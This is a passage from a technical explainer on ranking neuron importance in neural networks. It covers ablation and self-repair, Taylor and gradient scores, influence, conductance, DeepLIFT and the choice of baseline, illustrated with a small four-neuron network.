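Twenty neurons form only 190 pairs, but the smallest language model that Han and colleagues studied has about 1.3 million neurons, which form more than 800 billion pairs. Redundancy may also involve larger groups, of three neurons or thirty. Removing neurons cumulatively in random order and recording how accuracy falls requires less computation. Morcos and colleagues did this with several random orders for each network and found that networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best also withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst.

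These curves show how much a network depends on its neurons overall, but they do not rank individual neurons. The Shapley value, covered later, ranks them by averaging each neuron's effect over many removal orders.

Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage redundancy. It switches off a random fraction of neurons at each step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information into several neurons. In their experiments, networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy quickly.

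Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared ablation with other indicators in three slightly larger image classifiers. They mapped each network's neurons, placing those with similar activations close together, then coloured the map by activation size, by selectivity for a class and by the effect of removal. The three colourings highlighted different groups of neurons. They conclude that no single one of these indicators is enough to establish a neuron's importance. The comparison is mostly visual, so it doesn't show how much the indicators differ. They also note that removing one neuron cannot show whether it matters by itself or as part of a longer path through the network.

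### Self-repair in language models

In language models, later layers often offset part of the damage from a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is removed and later layers can respond to their altered input.

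For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of this self-repair.

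The four-neuron network repairs itself in the same sense. Its capped sum is $s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 4)$, with $s = 10$, so the extra ReLU subtracts 6. Removing $h_1$ lowers $s$ by 6, so the extra ReLU subtracts nothing and the capped sum stays at 4. The direct effect of $h_1$ is 6, the repair is 6 and the total effect is 0. The extra ReLU was already active before the removal, and nothing in the network detects the damage or switches on in response.

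Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in language models generally works this way. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons gradually towards their activations on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other units $r$ further along in the network:

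$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. The contributions followed nearly straight lines within the normal range of activations, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage should stay flat and then rise. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative, meaning that the unit opposed the core neurons less as their signal weakened. The evidence covers one task, and the units were chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

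*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers also partly cancel each other's outputs in undamaged models, in five of seven model families. A layer corrects the previous layer's output more strongly when that output is stronger, so weakening one layer automatically weakens the correction.

This may not explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divided the repair into parts, using the same Mary and John task. Removing ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads already known to suppress the answer, and 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and MLPs. The rest came mainly from the final normalisation step, which rescales the model's internal vector. The 0.51 could include more of the opposition that Ahmad and colleagues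 describe, but it could also include backups that contribute more after the removal.

Gupta and colleagues also found that repair was weaker in larger models. When a removal took away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the rest of the model made up the entire loss in Pythia-410M but only about a quarter of it in Pythia-12B. If this pattern extends to other tasks, single removals may be less misleading in large models than the early work on small ones suggests. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one attention head increased as a model was fine-tuned on the name task.

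### What a null result shows

If removing a neuron changes nothing, the neuron may be irrelevant, or something else may have made up for its loss. We can't always distinguish these cases by measuring the intact network. Suppose the small network had a fifth neuron with an activation of 4 and no connection to the output. It would have the same activation as $h_2$ and the same gradient of zero, and removing either neuron alone would change nothing. But once $h_1$ is gone, removing $h_2$ lowers the output by 4, while removing the fifth neuron still has no effect.

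Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this can happen and use the effect to search for backups. They remove a set of components known to matter, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining component grows. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help supply the correct name, but removing them lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

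Their score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage. The figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads and not to damage in general. The method requires knowing which components to remove first. The experiments also concern attention heads, so its value for individual neurons remains to be tested.

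Another option is to hold later parts of the network at their original activations, which prevents any repair. In the small network, removing $h_1$ while the extra ReLU still subtracts 6 lowers $m$ from 4 to −2. This drop of 6 is the direct effect of $h_1$, but no input could produce the resulting state, because the extra ReLU keeps the output it computed from a sum that included $h_1$.

When removing a neuron has little or no effect, other evidence can sometimes support the simpler explanation that the neuron does little. In the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied in 2019, removing any one of four of the 20 neurons had almost no effect. Their incoming weights had also barely changed from their random starting values, which suggests that training never gave them much of a role.

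## Sensitivity: the effect of a small change in a neuron

Removing neurons one at a time requires a separate run of the network for each neuron. For the smallest language model that Han and colleagues studied, that would take about 1.3 million runs per prompt. The gradient estimates all these effects at once.

### From the gradient to removal

In the four-neuron network, we can find the gradient of the quantity of interest $Q$ with respect to a neuron's activation $h_j$ by changing $h_j$ slightly while holding the rest of its layer fixed. Raising $h_3$ from 10 to 10.01 raises $m$ by 0.001, so its gradient is 0.1. The gradient for $h_4$ is −1. Raising $h_1$ or $h_2$ slightly has no effect, because their sum is already above the cap, so both gradients are 0.

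Setting an activation to zero is usually a large change rather than a small one. A Taylor expansion connects the two:

$$Q(h_j = 0) = Q(h_j) - h_j\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h_j} + \frac{h_j^2}{2}\,Q''(\xi)$$

The last term depends on how much the slope changes between the current activation and zero ($\xi$ is some point in between). Dropping it and rearranging gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

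$$E_j = Q(h_j) - Q(h_j = 0) \approx h_j\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h_j}$$

This estimate is called gradient times activation, or a first-order Taylor score. For a replacement value $v$ other than zero, it becomes $(h_j - v)\,\partial Q/\partial h_j$. Attribution patching uses this form, with $v$ set to the neuron's activation on a paired prompt.

The estimate takes little computation because of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. It starts at the output and works backwards, computing each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. A single backward pass therefore scores every neuron in the network for a given input, and typically takes a few times as long as running the network forwards.

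Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. *TriSP* (2026), a paper on pruning large language models, points out that Taylor scores require storing gradients for all the pretrained weights. Scoring only neurons does not require the weight gradients, but the backward pass still needs the stored activations from the forward pass.

### Taylor scores in pruning

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used this estimate to decide which filters to remove. Their quantity of interest is the loss $C$, the error measure that training minimises. They average the product over a filter's activation map $z_1, \dots, z_M$ and take the absolute value:

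$$\Theta = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}\, z_i\right|$$

The method computes this absolute value for each image and then averages over images. The absolute value matters because the signed products average to nearly zero once training has converged, even for filters that strongly affect individual images. The method then removes the lowest-scoring filter, retrains the network briefly and computes the scores again.

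To check the estimate, they also removed each filter individually and measured the absolute change in loss. The table gives the within-layer rank correlation between this change and each of three scores that take less computation. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones.

| Network and images | Weight size | Mean activation | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, bird species | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
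| VGG-16, flower species | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, bird species | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flower species | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The Taylor score does best on the birds and flowers, but weight size does about as well on ImageNet. A possible reason is that the bird and flower networks, which started out as ImageNet classifiers, kept large weights that the new task doesn't need. The size of these weights doesn't show that they are unneeded.

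These correlations hold only within layers. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the filters of the bird-trained VGG-16 together, the correlation fell to 0.14. Rescaling the scores in each layer to a common size raised it to 0.73.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) presents a later version of the score that avoids this rescaling. It multiplies each filter's output by a "gate", an extra number fixed at 1, and squares the gradient with respect to the gate to get the filter's score. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the sum of gradient times activation over the filter's map. On ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the measured effects of removing filters across all layers, compared with 0.587 for weight size and 0.287 for the 2016 score.

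The position of the gate strongly affected the correlation. In a ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolutional layer in each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation, a step that adjusts each filter's outputs to a standard mean and spread. With the gate before normalisation, it was 0.275. This is probably because normalisation cancels any small change in a filter's scale, so the gradient is close to zero, whereas setting the filter to zero destroys its signal.

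Taylor scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101 in one step and then retrained it, the error rate was 25.3%. Removing the filters in small groups and rescoring along the way gave 24.6%.

In language models, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) used gradients to choose which neurons to modify so that a model would forget hazardous knowledge. The model's score on a test of that knowledge fell to 24.4 with gradient-based selection, compared with 27.4 with selection by activation size alone and 30.1 with random selection. General knowledge was about the same in all three cases. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would give a score near 25.

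### Saturation and other failures of the estimate

In the four-neuron network, the estimate is exactly right for every neuron:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

It nevertheless misses the two neurons behind the decision. The output is saturated with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$, meaning that small changes in them don't affect it even though it depends on them. Adding their scores gives an estimate of 0 + 0 = 0 for removing both, but the actual effect is 4.

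(Layer-wise relevance propagation gave these neurons 2.4 and 1.6 earlier because it assigned nothing to biases. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that in a piecewise linear network the method reduces to the gradient times the input. If the bias of −4 inside the extra ReLU takes its share, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both score 0 here too.)

Saturation can also make the estimate wrong when only one neuron is removed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is 0, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

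The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs just above a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, so removing $x$ can lower it by at most 0.1. But the gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of 10.1. At $x = 9.9$ the estimate is 0, so increasing the input by only 0.2 raises the estimate by 10.1.

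In a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums, the estimate is exact as long as removing the neuron doesn't switch any later ReLU on or off, because the output then changes linearly with the neuron's activation. A switch is more likely when the activation is large or the neuron is followed by many layers.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested how common saturation is in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They gradually scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness. The score of the winning class levelled off before full brightness for every photograph, and at about a fifth of full brightness for most. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax is not the only cause.

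However, the softmax does shrink gradients further when the network is confident. The derivative of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1 - p)$. This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.006 when $p = 0.994$, the probability that GoogLeNet gave to "reflex camera" for one photograph. Most of the pixels with high gradients in that photograph lay outside the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of the image to the left of the camera and above it, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. They suggest that gradients saturate after a network has learned a feature well, when the input is far from the decision boundary. If so, gradients are least informative about the network's most confident decisions.

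Evidence from language models is mixed. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scaled down a model's internal vector at individual tokens of its reasoning, and the median effect on the answer was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. The test covered eight maths problems in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and errors for particular vectors could still be large. Each vector also combines the outputs of many neurons.

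Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found clearer failures of gradient-based predictions for individual coordinates of attention-head outputs, which they call neurons. They looked for coordinates they could change to make Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French without examples. They predicted each coordinate's benefit by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its average activations with and without examples in the prompt, then tested a sample of the 16 with the highest predicted benefit. Changing some of these lowered the correct word's logit, and the best size of change for one coordinate depended on the change made to another. These failures occurred even though they used a modified gradient designed to be more reliable than the raw one.

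### Distributional influence

Leino and colleagues use the gradient itself as the measure of importance, without multiplying it by the activation. They split the network $f$ into two functions at the layer of interest. The function $h$ turns the input $\mathbf{x}$ into the layer's activations $\mathbf{z}$, and $g$ turns those activations into the quantity of interest, so $f(\mathbf{x}) = g(h(\mathbf{x}))$. The influence of neuron $j$ is the gradient of $g$, averaged over the distribution of interest $P$:

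$$\chi_j(f, P) = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(\mathbf{x})} P(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}$$

For a finite set of equally weighted inputs, the integral is the mean gradient. The comparative quantity is the difference between two class scores, $f_a - f_b$. Using it to compare "sports car" with "convertible" singled out the hard roof. Across several photographs of sports cars, the filter with the most influence on this difference usually responded to the top of the car.

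In the four-neuron network, the influences for the single input used so far are 0, 0, 0.1 and −1. The second input, (1, 2, 10, 1), stays below the cap and gives gradients of 1, 1, 0.1 and −1, so the averages over both inputs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and −1. Averaging over a wider distribution can therefore reveal neurons whose gradients are zero on some inputs because of saturation, but positive and negative gradients on different inputs can also cancel.

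Leino and colleagues defend the definition with axioms. In a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. If the outputs of two models change at the same rate with an input everywhere in the distribution of interest, the input must have the same influence in both. If the distribution is a mixture, the influence must be the weighted average of the influences under its components. They prove that only the average gradient satisfies all three axioms. Two more axioms extend the result to hidden neurons. A neuron's influence must not depend on where the network is cut, provided that the neuron and its effect on the output stay the same, and a neuron that exactly reproduces an input must have that input's influence.

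Any measure that obeys the axioms will miss saturated neurons, mainly because of the second axiom. At the original input, $m$ has the same gradients as the simpler function $0.1h_3 - h_4$, which does not include $h_1$ or $h_2$, so the measure must give both neurons zero influence there. Leino and colleagues justify restricting the measure to the distribution of interest by arguing that a network's behaviour outside it is unpredictable. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction means that influence describes how the output would respond to small changes, not what produced it.

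Influence also depends on the scale of each neuron. The rescaling by $c$ described earlier divides a neuron's gradient by $c$ but leaves gradient times activation unchanged. With $c = 0.01$, $h_3$ would have the largest gradient in the network. The axioms allow this because the rescaled activation counts as a different quantity.

Dhamdhere and colleagues raise a related objection about signs. If a neuron's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the output falls with it, the influence is +1 even though the neuron lowered the output. To see how much this matters in practice, they removed filters from GoogLeNet one at a time and compared the change in the top class's logit with several scores, including the gradient averaged over scaled-down versions of each image. They repeated the test on a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The correlations were:

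| Score | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

They note that the test favours gradient times activation, which approximates removing one filter. The negative value is more informative. They attribute it to two things: influence ignores how far, and in which direction, the inputs moved from the baseline, and the input values in the sentiment network are mostly negative. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, not a neuron's share of the output, so the scores need not match the total change.

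### Cutting VGG16 down to its influential neurons

Influence did well in a test of sufficiency. Leino and colleagues took VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and turned it into a detector for one class at a time. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, they kept those with the most positive and the most negative average influence on the class and set the rest to zero. They tried various numbers of each and reported the best result, then did the same with neurons ranked by average activation. The table shows recall, the fraction of the class's images that each version recognised:

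| Class | Original network | Chosen by influence | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best influence-based detectors used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% (about 40) were enough to match the original network. Activation-based detectors needed at least half the neurons to match it, and they recognised nothing when they used about 1%.

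Removing neurons presumably improves recall so much because many of them supported competing classes, so the network chooses the target class more easily without them. A detector could also gain recall by labelling too many images "chainsaw". Every detector has a reported precision of 1.0, meaning no false alarms, which counts against this second explanation if the test included enough images of other classes. Whatever the cause, the improvement means that the smaller network makes different decisions from the original. The result shows that a few neurons are enough to recognise a class, but the original network may also have relied on others.

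In another test, Leino and colleagues switched off neurons in the same layer in order of influence. The class score fell almost as fast when they used the average ranking for the class as when they ranked the neurons separately for each image. So the influential neurons were largely the same across images of a class.

Removal tests on GoogLeNet were less favourable. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten most influential filters for each of 100 images, the predicted class changed for only five images. The two results are compatible, since neurons can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. The experiments also used different networks, layers and distributions of interest.

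### Sensitivity to changes in the input

"Neuron sensitivity" has a second meaning in research on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations chosen to make a network misclassify them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measure how far a neuron's own activation moves when an adversarial version $x_i'$ replaces the original image $x_i$:

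$$\sigma_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d_j}\,\lVert F_j(x_i) - F_j(x_i')\rVert_1$$

$F_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation map and $d_j$ is the number of positions in it, so $\sigma_j$ is the average absolute change per position over $N$ images. The formula does not include the network's output.

A neuron can therefore be sensitive in one sense and not in the other. Suppose the first input to the four-neuron network rises from 6 to 7 and the others stay the same. Then $h_1$ moves by 1, more than any other neuron, but its gradient is 0 and $m$ remains 4. Meanwhile $h_4$ doesn't move at all, although it has the largest gradient. To a first approximation, the change in output combines both kinds of sensitivity:

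$$\Delta m \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}\,\Delta h_j$$

A neuron contributes to a change in the output only if its activation changes and the output responds to it. Adversarial alterations are designed to change the output, so one would expect the neurons whose activations change most to matter more than average. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate link in the second-to-last layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between $\sigma_j$ and the neuron's activation times its weight into the wrong class the attack targeted averaged 0.428 over the ten classes.

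Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor below 1. Accuracy on ordinary images collapsed when the factor reached about 0.7, while doing the same to an equal number of less sensitive neurons had little effect. One weakness of this control is that neurons with large activations tend to have large absolute changes, and multiplying a large activation by 0.7 removes more signal. Dividing the change by the size of the activation would correct for scale. Zhang and colleagues use such a ratio to compare layers, but not to choose neurons for this test.

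Their training experiments provide stronger evidence that sensitive neurons matter for robustness. Accuracy under a strong attack was 0.1% after ordinary training and 37.4% after adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Adversarial training also made neurons less sensitive throughout the network. Adding a penalty on changes in the most sensitive 10% of neurons raised accuracy to 39.6%. Applying the same penalty to all neurons gave 37.9%, and applying it to a random 10% gave 35.5%.

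## Contribution accumulated from a baseline to the input

The gradient at the actual input misses $h_1$ and $h_2$ because the output has already levelled off there. Closer to the baseline, the output still responds to both neurons, so one remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, does this for input features such as pixels. It moves in a straight line from the baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and gives feature $i$ the score

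$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)} d\alpha$$

$F$ is the quantity of interest, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, and $x(\alpha)$ is the input at that point. With a black baseline, the method gradually brightens the photograph and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its final value.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons using the chain rule. If every route from the input to the output passes through a layer, an input feature can affect $F$ only through that layer's neurons:

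$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Keeping only the term for neuron $j$ and adding up over the input features gives the neuron's conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A single term of the outer sum is the part of one pixel's contribution that passes through the neuron.

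Conductances satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of a layer's neurons add up to the change in the output. To prove it, add the formula over all the neurons in the layer. The chain rule then turns the sum back into the gradient with respect to the inputs:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{dF}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

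Since every layer's scores add up to the same total, neurons in a narrow layer get larger scores on average than neurons in a wide one, which makes it harder to rank neurons across layers. The proof fails for the MLP neurons of a transformer. Each layer adds its MLP's output to the token's existing vector, so information can bypass the neurons, and their conductances account for only part of the change in the network's output.

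A neuron has zero conductance if changing it never affects the output, or if changing the inputs never affects the neuron. A neuron with a constant activation of 10 therefore scores zero however large its output weight, as it does under mean ablation. Rescaling a neuron by $c$ does not change its conductance, because the factors of $c$ in the two derivatives cancel.

In the four-neuron network, the inputs along the path are $\alpha(6, 4, 10, 1)$. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ equals $10\alpha$, so it reaches the cap of 4 when $\alpha = 0.4$. The slope of the output with respect to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 1 for the first 40% of the path and 0 for the rest.

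| Neuron | Change in activation | Average gradient | Conductance | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | −0.1 | 4 | 0 |

Conductance ranks the two redundant neurons first, and their combined score of 4 matches the effect of removing both. The average gradient is the influence measure from the previous section, with the points on the path as the distribution of interest. It also detects $h_1$ and $h_2$, but it does not account for how much each activation changed.

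### Tests on image and text classifiers

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductances for the top class's logit in GoogLeNet on 100 photographs. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted class. Only three photographs needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten most influential filters rarely had this effect, as we saw in the previous section. The paper does not give the corresponding figures for gradient times activation or for random filters, so this test shows only that conductance did better than influence.

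In the test that removed one filter at a time, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effects of removal, which was higher than influence and activation but lower than gradient times activation, at 0.92. The test seems to have used each method's own top ten filters, in which case the correlations are not based on the same set of filters.

Dhamdhere and colleagues note that this test favours gradient times activation, which approximates a single removal. In the four-neuron network, the correlation with single removals is exactly 1 for gradient times activation and only 0.56 for conductance, even though gradient times activation misses the two neurons that put cat ahead. A lower correlation is therefore weak evidence against conductance.

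Their other main test was feature selection. They took four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five kinds of boat, and averaged each filter's score over about 30 training images per class. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of the highest-scoring filters and tested it on about 20 new images per class. The table gives accuracy over the four sets, where guessing would give 20%:

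| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |
| Influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |

Conductance has a clear lead with five filters. With 20, it leads gradient times activation by only 3.4 points, which could be chance with roughly 400 test images. The test also measures whether a filter's activations carry information about the class, which the original network may not use.

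In the sentiment network, the correlation between conductance and the effect of removing filters one at a time was 0.88. Measured by conductance across about 4,000 sentences, nearly all of the 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. A few filters had high conductance for the phrase "not bad", and most of the other sentences in which they scored highly contained negations, such as "never boring".

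Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, compared conductance with random selection for choosing which filters to remove from ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. They averaged conductances over the training images and removed filters in an early convolutional layer by setting them to zero. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the highest-scoring filters first, and generally stayed higher than under random removal when they removed the lowest-scoring first. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, which they attribute to importance being spread evenly across that layer.

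They also tested the version of the score that covers only some of the pixels. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked neurons by how much of the right-hand light's contribution passed through them. After they removed the top 1%, the network's confidence was still above 0.99, but the integrated gradients had moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance scattered the integrated gradients over a broad area. The example suggests that conductance can link neurons to particular evidence in an image, and that the network could use other evidence to reach the same answer.

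### A cheaper formula

The original formula requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal tests to 100 photographs because the computation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way to avoid most of this work. On a straight path, $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes with $\alpha$. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral therefore gives

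$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right) d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The bracket is the chain rule for the neuron's own rate of change, so the individual inputs drop out. In practice, one divides the path into $n$ steps and computes

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\left(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

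Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ steps. Each step needs one forward pass for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients, which cover all neurons at once. This version of conductance is also called neuron integrated gradients.

Checking completeness can show when there are too few steps. With only four steps in the small network, the scores are 1.5, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 2.5 instead of 4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total for input features within 5% of the correct value, but its translation model needed 100 to 1,000. A correct total does not guarantee that the individual scores are accurate, since their errors can cancel.

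### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, then replaces the gradient of each nonlinearity with a ratio of differences. If a ReLU's input changes by $\Delta a$ and its output by $\Delta y$, the ratio is

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta a}$$

These ratios multiply backwards through the network as gradients do, and the resulting scores also satisfy completeness. In the small network, the input to the extra ReLU rises from −4 to 6 and its output rises from 0 to 6, so the ratio is 0.6. The capped sum is $s$ minus this output, so its multiplier is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ again receive scores of 2.4 and 1.6.

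Conductance and DeepLIFT can disagree when several nonlinearities follow one another. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that DeepLIFT can give different scores in two networks that compute the same function. Suppose two neurons have activations $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, which rise steadily from zero along the path. For non-negative activations, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1 - b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) - b)$ are always equal. Conductance gives the neurons scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both expressions. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the first expression, but 2 and −1 for the second.

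Both methods have trouble when the output depends on two neurons being active together. Suppose the output is $\min(h_1, h_2)$, with activations of 1 and 3. The smaller activation limits the output along the whole path, so the first neuron scores 1 and the second scores 0, even though removing either neuron would reduce the output to zero. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each neuron 0.5, as does the Shapley value.

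Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) compared the methods on a digit classifier. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer that had changed most from the baseline and reset them to their baseline activations. They compared the resulting drop in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.1 for DeepLIFT with ratios alone and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the later layers. Conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps and DeepLIFT took about 15, although better batching would have narrowed the gap.

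Raising the number of integration steps from 10 to 100 did not reduce the error for conductance, so imprecise integration was not the main cause. Completeness only guarantees that the scores sum to the effect of resetting the whole layer, so they can still mispredict the effect of resetting a tenth of it.

### The choice of baseline

A conductance explains the change from a particular baseline, so a different baseline can give a different ranking. The table shows the conductances for three baselines in the small network, with the same final input each time:

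| Baseline | $m$ at baseline | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| (1, 2, 10, 1) | 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 5, 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the second baseline, the scores account for the difference between $m = 3$ and $m = 4$, so $h_3$ and $h_4$, which are the same in both cases, score zero. The third baseline is the input at half strength, which already exceeds the cap, so the two neurons behind the decision score zero, as they do with the plain gradient.

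*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with no signal and a network output near zero, such as a black image. But as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, this baseline always gives black pixels an attribution of zero, even when they help the network recognise a blackbird. A similar problem can affect hidden neurons. A filter that detects dark regions is already active on the black image, so it may get little credit for recognising the blackbird.

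One response is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image, or a random sample of training images. By completeness, the averaged scores sum to the difference between the output for the image being explained and the average output over the baselines. Training images are realistic, but using them changes the question to why the output for this image differs from that for a typical image.

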